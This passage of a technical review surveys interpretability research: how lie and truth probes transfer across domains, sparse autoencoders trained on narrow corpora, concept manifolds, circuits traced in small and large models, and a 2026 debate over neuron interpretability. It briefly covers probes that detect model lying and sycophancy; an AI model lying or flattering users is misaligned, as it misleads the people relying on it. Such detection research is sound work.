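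The judge's descriptions are interpretations based on only 16 examples per component. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the chosen components from the running model to see whether its behaviour changed, and they used only one model and one training dataset. Their method is still easy to try in a narrow testbed, where a person, rather than the judge, could read the examples. If one component of the tennis activations separates Spanish names from English ones, the researcher can remove that component before training the handedness probe.

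### A missing concept or a missed direction

A probe trained in one domain may fail in another because the model has no general concept for it to detect, or because the model has one but the probe learned a different direction that separated the training examples equally well.

Ying and colleagues argue that probes often transfer poorly because training on one domain fails to find a direction that works across domains. A single probe trained on all their domains, including both kinds of lying, did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe, so one direction can separate the examples in every domain.

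But a joint probe can succeed without a shared concept. Suppose true statements in geography differ from false ones along a direction $u$, and true equations differ from false ones along a direction $v$ at right angles to it. If geography activations do not vary along $v$ and arithmetic activations do not vary along $u$, a probe with the weights

$$w = u + v$$

works in both domains. It has combined two specific directions, and there is no reason to expect it to work in biology. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Adding together seven probes trained on separate tasks worked about as well as training one probe on all seven, and both were only slightly worse than the separate probes.

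Holding out a domain from the joint training can distinguish these possibilities. When Azizian and colleagues did this, the probes trained on six tasks did badly on the seventh. They also combined the other six probes, using labels from the seventh task to find the best combination, but the result did not match a probe trained directly on that task.

This is better evidence against a general direction than a failure between two tasks, but it isn't conclusive. All six probes may have missed the same direction, in which case no combination of them would recover it. Yoo and Skapars found useful components that their original probe had largely missed. Six tasks may also be too few. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

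Part of the disagreement is about what the probes are meant to detect. Ying and colleagues mostly asked whether a statement is true, while Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model's own answer is correct. A model may get a biology question wrong because it never learned the fact, and a mathematics problem wrong because it made a mistake halfway through. The activations before those two errors could differ even if the model represents the truth of statements the same way across domains.

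A model may also have both general and specific directions. Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked across their domains and could still train probes that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others. In another experiment, they removed everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. New probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but some no longer worked in one another's. Some directions therefore seem to work in several domains but not all.

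Further training of a model can change how well probes work in another domain. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the version trained to act as an assistant. The Qwen models showed the same change only when the team limited the size of the probes' weights more strongly, so the comparison can depend on the probe's settings. A result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

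Even a direction that works in every domain may have little to do with how the model produces its answers. Ying and colleagues added different truth directions to the activations of Llama-8B and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the preference, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model may use only those. The general direction also contained information about sycophancy, which was irrelevant to these questions, so other questions might give a different result.

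## Learning feature dictionaries from a narrow corpus

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so one trained on tennis reports might reveal concepts that the researcher had not thought of. But the researcher still chooses the text, and that choice affects which latents the dictionary contains and how separate they look.

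### How the corpus enters the equations

As in the first section, an SAE encodes an activation $h$ as $f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ and rebuilds it as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$, where each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one latent. Training minimises the average of $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(h)\|_1$ over the corpus. Researchers usually fix each column of $W_{dec}$ at length 1, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

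The corpus enters through the average. Suppose a concept occurs at a share $p$ of the tokens and adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation, in a direction that nothing else uses. Without a latent for it, the error at each of those tokens is $a^2$. With a latent whose activation is $f$, the cost is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The latent therefore reduces the average loss by

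$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Take an invented case with $a = 4$ and $\lambda = 2$, so that each occurrence saves 9. If the concept of a let occurs once in a million tokens of general text, its latent saves 0.000009. An equally strong concept from contract law that occurs once in 10,000 tokens saves 100 times as much, so it has a better claim to a place in a small dictionary. In tennis reports, lets might occur once in 500 tokens, which raises the saving to 0.018, while contract law hardly comes up.

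A concept present at every token needs no latent, because the decoder bias $b_{dec}$ can supply it. A dictionary trained only on text about tennis may therefore have no latent for tennis.

Concepts that always occur together tend to share a latent. Suppose every left-hander in the corpus is Spanish, and that each property adds a vector of length 4, at right angles to the other. Two separate latents lower the loss by 9 + 9 = 18 per occurrence. A single latent for the sum of the vectors, which has length 5.66, lowers it by $(5.66 - 1)^2 \approx 21.7$ and uses one fewer latent. The dictionary would then contain a latent for "left-handed and Spanish", even if the model represents the two properties separately.

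Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage in the example above, where the best activation was 3 although the concept had a length of 4. Whether a concept gets a latent still depends on how often it occurs.

A curated prompt set is usually far too small to train an SAE. If the 240 tennis prompts gave 240 different activations of equal length, a TopK dictionary with 240 latents could use one latent for each prompt. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, without learning any concepts.

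### The case for narrow training

General dictionaries do miss much of what is specific to a domain. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE on educational web pages, using activations from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B. They measured its explained variance,

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|h_n - \hat{h}_n\|_2^2}{\sum_n \|h_n - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

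where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The explained variance was 0.719 on general text, 0.571 on chemistry, 0.455 on Russian and 0.348 on Japanese. A larger dictionary would help, but Koriagin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reliable coverage of rare concepts would take billions of latents.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on medical text perform markedly better on such text than SAEs trained on broad data, and that changing their latents gives more precise control over the model's behaviour in that domain. It also cites a case in which SAEs trained on general text failed to capture how a chat model refuses requests, even though refusal is a common and familiar behaviour in chat models. The paper also criticises standard tests, including one that uses latents for the first letter of a word, which is a poor way to judge a medical dictionary.

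Other medical dictionaries have a different purpose. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs on the vectors a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. The training objective rewards correct matches as well as good reconstruction, so the dictionary does not depend on the text alone. The paper reports that the latents remain useful on five medical collections left out of training. This is a fair test of transfer within medicine, but it cannot show what the latents respond to outside it. *MedSAE* (2025) applies an SAE to a model that links medical images with text, and uses another model to name the latents. It leaves open whether they would generalize to other hospitals and patients, and calls for medical experts to check them.

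### Fitting a dictionary to another one's errors

Koriagin and colleagues wanted to add a domain to an existing dictionary without retraining it. They left the general SAE unchanged and computed its error $e = h - \hat{h}$ on text from the new domain. They then trained a small domain dictionary to predict that error from the original activation:

$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}^{res}\,g(W_{enc}^{res}h + b_{enc}^{res})$$

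The final reconstruction is $\hat{h} + \hat{e}$. The domain dictionary's decoder has no constant term, so the dictionary adds nothing when none of its latents is active. It had 1,024 latents, of which an average of five were active per token during training. The team trained it on a billion tokens from each domain.

They compared this with two simpler methods: adding 1,024 new latents to the general dictionary and training only those, and retraining the whole general dictionary on the domain. The table gives the explained variance for each method. The general column shows a range where the result depended on which domain they added.

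| Method | General text | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| With a domain dictionary for its errors | 0.717–0.719 | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| With 1,024 new latents | 0.708–0.716 | 0.774 | 0.726 | 0.741 |
| Retrained on the domain | 0.448–0.517 | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.829 |

Retraining gives by far the best dictionary for the domain, but that dictionary then works very poorly on everything else. Fitting errors keeps the general dictionary intact but has only a small advantage over adding latents. Adding latents did slightly better on chemistry and Russian, though with more latents active at once (71 compared with 62 for Russian).

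The domain dictionary also better preserves the language model's predictions. When the team replaced the model's activations on Russian text with the general dictionary's reconstructions, the average loss in predicting the next token was 4.716, equivalent to choosing among about 112 equally likely tokens. The domain dictionary lowered the loss to 2.060, equivalent to about 8 tokens. However, the method needs plenty of text, since domain dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

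Koriagin and colleagues also tested whether the new latents are meaningful, since better reconstruction doesn't establish this. They used a detection score, which measures how well a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. The chemistry latents averaged 0.75, and a sample of general latents averaged 0.67. But they scored the chemistry latents on chemistry text and the general ones on web pages, so the difference may come partly from the text. They also looked up the general latents most similar to five of the chemistry latents. The closest match to "hydrogen chemistry" was about personal relationships, which suggests that the general dictionary had no equivalent.

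### The Ajax latent

A latent can look specific because the corpus contains only one of the things it responds to. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a TopK dictionary of 12,288 latents on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, using E5, a search model that turns each sentence into a single vector. Latent 1427 is active for sentences about the Dutch football club Ajax, a British warship of the same name, and the hero of the Trojan War. Shin and Kim label it as having several meanings.

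A researcher who read this latent's activations only on football reports would see only sentences about the club, and the label "about Ajax the football club" could have 100% precision. If 600 of every 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that activate the same latent were about the club, the label's precision there would be 60%. Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT neuron, which seemed to be about songs when examined on one corpus, has the same problem.

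Training the dictionary on football reports would not necessarily remove the other meanings. Suppose the name "Ajax" adds a vector of length 3, and the idea of the club adds one of length 4 at right angles to it. The two always occur together in football reports, so the dictionary is likely to give them one latent, pointing in the combined direction. A sentence about the club has a projection of 5 on that direction. A sentence about the warship includes only the name's vector, so its projection is $3 \times 3/5 = 1.8$. The "club" latent may therefore be weakly active for the ship, depending on the encoder's threshold, but researchers could not observe this in the training corpus because it never mentions the ship.

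Measuring the overlap between latents doesn't reveal this either. Shin and Kim report an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.041 between their latents and treat this as evidence that the latents represent distinct concepts. Random directions in the same 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025. Low similarity shows that the latents point in different directions, but each could still mix several meanings.

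Researchers can fix this by running a narrow dictionary on broad text before naming its latents. They should look at moderate activations as well as the strongest ones, since the warship in the example would not appear in the top ten sentences. It also helps to search for specific likely confusions, such as the one between Arsenal and weapons stores in a dictionary of football clubs.

### Choosing latents from a general dictionary

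A researcher can avoid part of the problem by starting with a general dictionary and selecting the latents that belong to the domain. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* does this for a biology textbook. It uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, with about 65,000 latents at each of two layers. For contrast, it uses textbooks on modern history and geology, which share the biology textbook's style but not its subject.

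Latents are selected in two stages. A latent is shortlisted if it is active often enough in the biology book, is more typical of that book than of the others, or is concentrated in particular chapters. Each shortlisted latent then has a file with its proposed description and examples from all the books. A latent stays only if the examples show the concept, the concept belongs to biology, and the contrast examples do not fit the concept equally well.

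This procedure would probably expose the Ajax latent if the contrasts included naval history or Greek myths, but it might not if geology were the only contrast. The choice of contrasts therefore matters almost as much as the choice of domain, and the best contrasts are subjects that use the domain's words differently. Selecting latents also cannot add ones that the general dictionary lacks, and the low explained variance on chemistry suggests that a specialised field may have many of these.

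The paper links the selected latents by how often they occur in the same sentences. If latent $a$ is active in $C_{aa}$ sentences, $b$ in $C_{bb}$, and both in $C_{ab}$, the strength of the link is

$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

For latents active in 40 and 50 sentences, with 30 in common, this is 30/60 = 0.5. A map built from these links places material from the same chapter close together, which the paper takes as evidence that the map reflects how concepts are organised. The map's layout doesn't use chapter labels, but the selection of latents does. A latent can be shortlisted for being concentrated in certain chapters, so some of the structure may come from the selection. Repeating the selection with sentences assigned to chapters at random would show how much.

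### Concepts that form curves

An SAE describes activations as sums of directions, which suits concepts that are either present or absent, but some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote sentence templates in which only one thing changed, such as the day, the year or the temperature. When they plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along the main directions of variation, the values formed smooth curves, with the days of the week in a loop. They call such curves and surfaces concept manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from one day to the next also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the curves are not just an artifact of plotting.

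A dictionary can represent such a curve in more than one way. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every day, with one or two active at a time. Each axis needs two latents because activations cannot be negative. Seven latents, one per day, can also reconstruct every day, with only one active at a time. The activations add up to about 1.27 on average with four latents and to exactly 1 with seven, so the sparsity penalty favours seven if the dictionary has enough latents.

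A dictionary trained on a corpus about calendars would have room for a separate latent for each day, because days would account for more of the variation. A researcher who found seven clean latents might conclude that the model has seven separate concepts. The list of latents would not show that the model arranges the days in a circle, with Monday next to Tuesday. Finer latents are the main reason to train on a narrow corpus, but they can be pieces of something that the model represents as a whole.

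Bhalla and colleagues describe three outcomes. In **capture**, a small group of latents covers the whole curve, and the same group is active throughout. In **shattering**, each latent covers its own section. In **dilution**, many latents cover overlapping sections. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best when the SAE used about four latents at a time, and worse with fewer or more.

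For Llama-3.1-8B they trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens of general text and kept those with an explained variance above 0.85. Even in these SAEs, the usual result was dilution, with many more latents needed to reconstruct a curve well than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where most of the team works, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled cold weather is active at one end of the curve, and one labelled extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to a single scale.

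The team looked for such groups without labels by checking which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered the known curves for temperature and colour, and revealed a scale of uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. Comparing the latents' directions worked much less well. The team considers the co-activation method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

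### Testing a recovered shape

Curated sets of words can also be used to recover a whole category. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests ten methods for doing this on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years). GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending with each word, such as one about the Great Pyramid that ends with "Egypt", and the researchers read the activation just before the final word. The control set contains assorted words such as "king" and "window", but it also includes "bird", "bus" and "train", which overlap with the animal and vehicle concepts.

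Most of the methods describe a concept as a centre $b$ plus any combination of a few directions, the columns of $L$:

$$s = Lq + b$$

The team picked random points $s$ from this region and mixed them into the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. A good region for animals should make the model mention many different animals without making its answer worse. The final score, from 0 to 2, combines ratings of relevance, variety, fluency and how well the model follows the request.

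| Method | Average score on Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|
| Differences between word averages, around the centre | 1.59 |
| Random directions around the centre | 1.39 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |
| Directions of selected SAE latents | 0.99 |
| One direction for the whole concept | 0.68–1.04 |

On this model, random directions around the right centre did nearly as well as the best method, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has found the right shape. Random directions did substantially worse on the three larger models, so the recovered directions contributed more there.

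The low score for SAEs is weak evidence about dictionaries trained on a narrow corpus, because Appapogu and colleagues used existing general SAEs and chose the latents that best predicted each concept. For the SAEs, they also sampled around zero instead of the concept's centre, and other methods lost much of their advantage when the team removed the centre from them too.

For the days of the week, the team also tried a closed curve through the seven averages. The curve scored higher than the best flat region on Gemma-3-27B (1.93 versus 1.84) but lower on Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 versus 1.81). The researchers supplied the order of the days, so the Gemma result shows that a loop works but not that the method discovered it.

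The regions extended beyond the words used to find them. In Gemma-3-1B, the region from one of the flat methods produced about 72 mentions of animals not in its training list, compared with 36 for the SAE latents. This is useful evidence for a narrow testbed, since a method that had only memorised the list would have produced very few.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Even with a fixed corpus, training can produce different dictionaries. If a concept varies evenly around a full circle, rotating the four latents in the earlier example by any angle leaves the average loss unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so two runs can end at different angles.

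In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same text, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

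The differences matter less than that figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each latent how likely a similar one is to appear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. But groups of unstable latents often covered the same few dimensions in every run and, as with the circle, divided them up differently each time.

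A researcher with a tennis dictionary can therefore train it several times and check which latents recur. If a latent for left-handers appears in only one run, it may be an arbitrary part of a broader feature. Recurring in every run doesn't prove that a latent represents a single concept, though, because a latent for "left-handed and Spanish" would also recur if the two traits always occurred together in the corpus.

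Some latents may also depend little on what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the random versions had similar reconstruction scores, and automatically written descriptions of their latents scored about as well, which is another case of the dead-salmon problem. A random network still carries information about its input words, so an SAE trained on one could plausibly have a latent that responds to the word "Ajax".

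Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models, along with measures of how abstract a latent is. A narrow testbed can supply such a measure when the correct answers are known. On chess and Othello, SAEs recovered far less of the board from random networks than from trained ones. For tennis, a researcher could look for a latent that is active for lets under several descriptions but inactive when the same words describe a fault.

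## What findings in a narrow domain say about larger models

Suppose a linear probe predicts an athlete's sport almost perfectly from Pythia 2.8B's activations, and a researcher wants to use this result to draw conclusions about a current commercial model processing newspaper text. Both the text and the model are different, so the researcher needs to test the effect of each change separately.

A researcher can test whether a finding from athlete prompts holds on other text by running the same probe on Pythia's activations for newspaper articles. The same probe can't test whether the finding holds in a larger model, even on the same athlete prompts. The larger model's activations usually have a different number of dimensions, and even in two models of equal size the same dimension may not represent the same thing. The researcher can carry over only a description of the finding, such as "early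 layers retrieve the sport at the last token of the name, and later attention heads copy it to the end of the prompt".

Researchers often pair narrow tasks with small models because both reduce the resources an experiment needs. But they can also study a narrow task in a large model.

### Line breaks in a commercial model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, determines where to break a line. Many training texts, such as emails, source code and court rulings, have lines of limited width. In one prompt, a line holds at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", does not fit, so the model should start a new line.

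The model receives only a list of tokens, with no indication of how long each one is, so it can't see when a line is nearly full the way a person can. To decide where to break a line, it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word, which it has not written yet, will fit in the remaining space.

The team took varied prose, removed the line breaks and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, so they knew the character count at every token. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability, whatever the width. The testbed is narrow because it concerns a single behaviour, although the prose covers many subjects.

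Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages, which formed a twisting curve similar to a helix. Ten latents from a large general dictionary covered overlapping sections of the curve. For example, one was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. From that result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

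The curve helps the model compare two numbers. An attention head decides where to attend by taking the dot product of vectors at two positions. If the model stored the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ as distances along a line, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$. This grows with either number and does not show when they are close. In a simplified version with a circle, the count is at

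$$u(i) = (\cos\theta i,\ \sin\theta i)$$

and the head can rotate this vector by a fixed angle before comparing it with the vector for the width. If the rotation $R_\epsilon$ moves the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters, then

$$u(k)^\top R_\epsilon\, u(i) = \cos\big(\theta(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, as long as the numbers do not go all the way round the circle. The team found several heads that work like this on the real curve, each with a different offset. One of them gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but three together could distinguish all the relevant values.

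The model's late layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat surface can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. A surface fitted to average activations predicted the actual line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

Attention heads in the first layers compute the character count. Each estimates it by multiplying the number of tokens since the last break by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

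### Testing the explanation

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that contain the curve and compared the damage with that from removing six random dimensions. The removal had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

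Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

The team then examined the counting heads on other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a marker in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token. The few with a large effect were mostly related to code. Ordinary prose alone would not have revealed this behaviour, so researchers studying a large model still need to test it on other kinds of text.

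The team had first tried to explain the behaviour with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They had not thought to distinguish the line width from the current count, or expected the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the general dictionary's latents, but reading the texts that activated those latents was also confusing, because dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the team tested them on the narrow testbed's prompts, where the counts were known.

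The explanation does not cover how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. The team relied on latents to explain the choice of the next word and had no comparable geometric account of it. Still, the study shows that a model's size does not by itself prevent researchers from tracing a narrow behaviour and testing the result causally.

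### Circuits in small and large models

Earlier studies of this kind mostly used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They traced the answer to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is the set of components that carry out a task, together with their connections. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

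Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number greater than 11. They found neurons in the MLP layers that together lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

In the same year, Lieberum and colleagues tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model turns the answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. They could not have used smaller models in the same family instead, because those did little better than guessing.

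Patching and related methods worked on Chinchilla, a much larger model, and identified a small group of important attention heads and MLP layers. The heads were harder to explain. They seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers changed the prompt's format by replacing A, B, C and D with random labels.

Some evidence suggests that circuits recur in models of different sizes. Tigges, Hanna and others (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits, including those for the two GPT-2 tasks, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The same types of components and the same overall algorithm often reappeared, but the heads that performed each function could change during training, and larger models tended to have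 larger circuits. A description such as "some heads copy the remaining name" should therefore carry over more reliably than a list of heads.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) changed the prompts instead of the model. In one variant of the task with Mary and John, both names appeared twice, so a circuit that works by rejecting the repeated name should have failed. GPT-2 small still performed well, using the same heads with some additional connections. The original study had found the right components but described their function too narrowly.

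Studying small models may even help explain the less tidy aspects of larger ones. Gong reports in *Signal in the Noise* (2026) that two small models shared counterintuitive patterns of interference between features. Interventions based on those patterns predictably changed the behaviour of larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, and did not require access to their internals. This is evidence about shared patterns of interference, but it does not show whether a whole circuit stays the same in larger models.

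### The greater-than circuit with newer tools

A circuit can look different even when the model and the task stay the same. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined the greater-than task in GPT-2 small using a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in this transcoder can help predict the outputs of one MLP layer and all later ones, whereas each latent in the Othello work helped predict the output of only one layer. The team trained the dictionary of about 590,000 latents on 100 million tokens of web text.

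The researchers selected the most influential latents for the prompt about a war that began in 1711. They then changed the starting year to every other two-digit value and measured which answers each latent favoured. If $v_f$ is the sum of the vectors that latent $f$ adds in all the layers it writes to, its direct effect on the score for year $t$ is

$$v_f \cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector from which the model computes that score.

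Several latents seemed relevant to the task, but they did not closely match the neurons in the original study. One of the most influential raised the scores of large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could raise the score of 62 even when the starting year was 1790, which makes 62 too early. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a table than a general rule for comparing numbers.

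Other latents had no obvious role in the task. One favoured even numbers after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as at "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. A researcher who saw only the greater-than prompts would probably have called it a latent for even numbers.

The team concluded that the transcoder had found useful structure with much less manual work, but that the overall picture was less clean, perhaps partly because they chose the latents with a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had averaged over many. The difference cannot come from the model, since both studies used GPT-2 small. A messier circuit in a larger model could likewise come from the method, so a researcher would need to use the same tools and prompts on both models to show that size is responsible.

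### The October 2026 dispute about neurons

The studies above look for a few components that matter for one task. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim about the neurons of language models.

Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Cammarata accepts that the neurons in early test models looked muddled but argues that researchers, including himself, misread the cause.

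His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

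He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out into related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate this neuron could look arbitrary to someone who had not followed its development.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

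A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron that reads the vector $x$ has the activation

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the layer's output, where SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs. The activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add the vector $w_{out}$ or subtract it. The positive and negative activations are its two poles.

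Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on the model. But it gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that is strongly positive for basketball and strongly negative for contract law counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of each neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs can still be unrelated.

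### How comparable the figures are

Some supporters compared the 90% with much lower results from 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls the new work an important contribution but warns that the comparison is not like for like. The older and newer studies measured different things:

| Model and year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model, 2023 | Human rating of the median neuron, out of 14 | 0 |
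| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that counted as interpretable on the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The most useful comparison is between Hindustan Times's two figures for GPT-2 XL, 1.7% and about 70%. The weights are identical, so the rise must come from better tools, different criteria or both, and it isn't evidence about larger models. Only the remaining difference, between GPT-2 XL's 70% and Qwen3-32B's 90%, could reflect the model. But the two models also differ in age, architecture and training data, and one figure counts neurons while the other counts poles.

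The percentage also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that including weak activations adds related meanings. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He regards the 90% as a rough indication and warns against relying on the exact number.

Nanda, who led the athletes study, thinks the definition is too loose. In a reply to Cammarata reported by the International Business Times, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete account of a model. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

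Other critics were harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's do not directly contradict each other, because a researcher might recognise the main subject of most neurons and still understand very little about how they work together. But Nanda's objection to the definition does apply to the 90% figure. Independent raters could settle it by labelling a random sample of neurons under rules fixed in advance.

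### What later tests add

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many parts called experts and uses a router to send each token to only a few of them.

The team grouped each neuron's activations by the role they played in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A testbed about American states could miss the tornado role entirely.

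AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage of text. The model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds plausible, but it has the same problem with rare concepts as the probes discussed earlier. If the error rate is 5% for both kinds of passage and the neuron fires in one passage in 100, only about 16% of the passages the model picks out will activate it.

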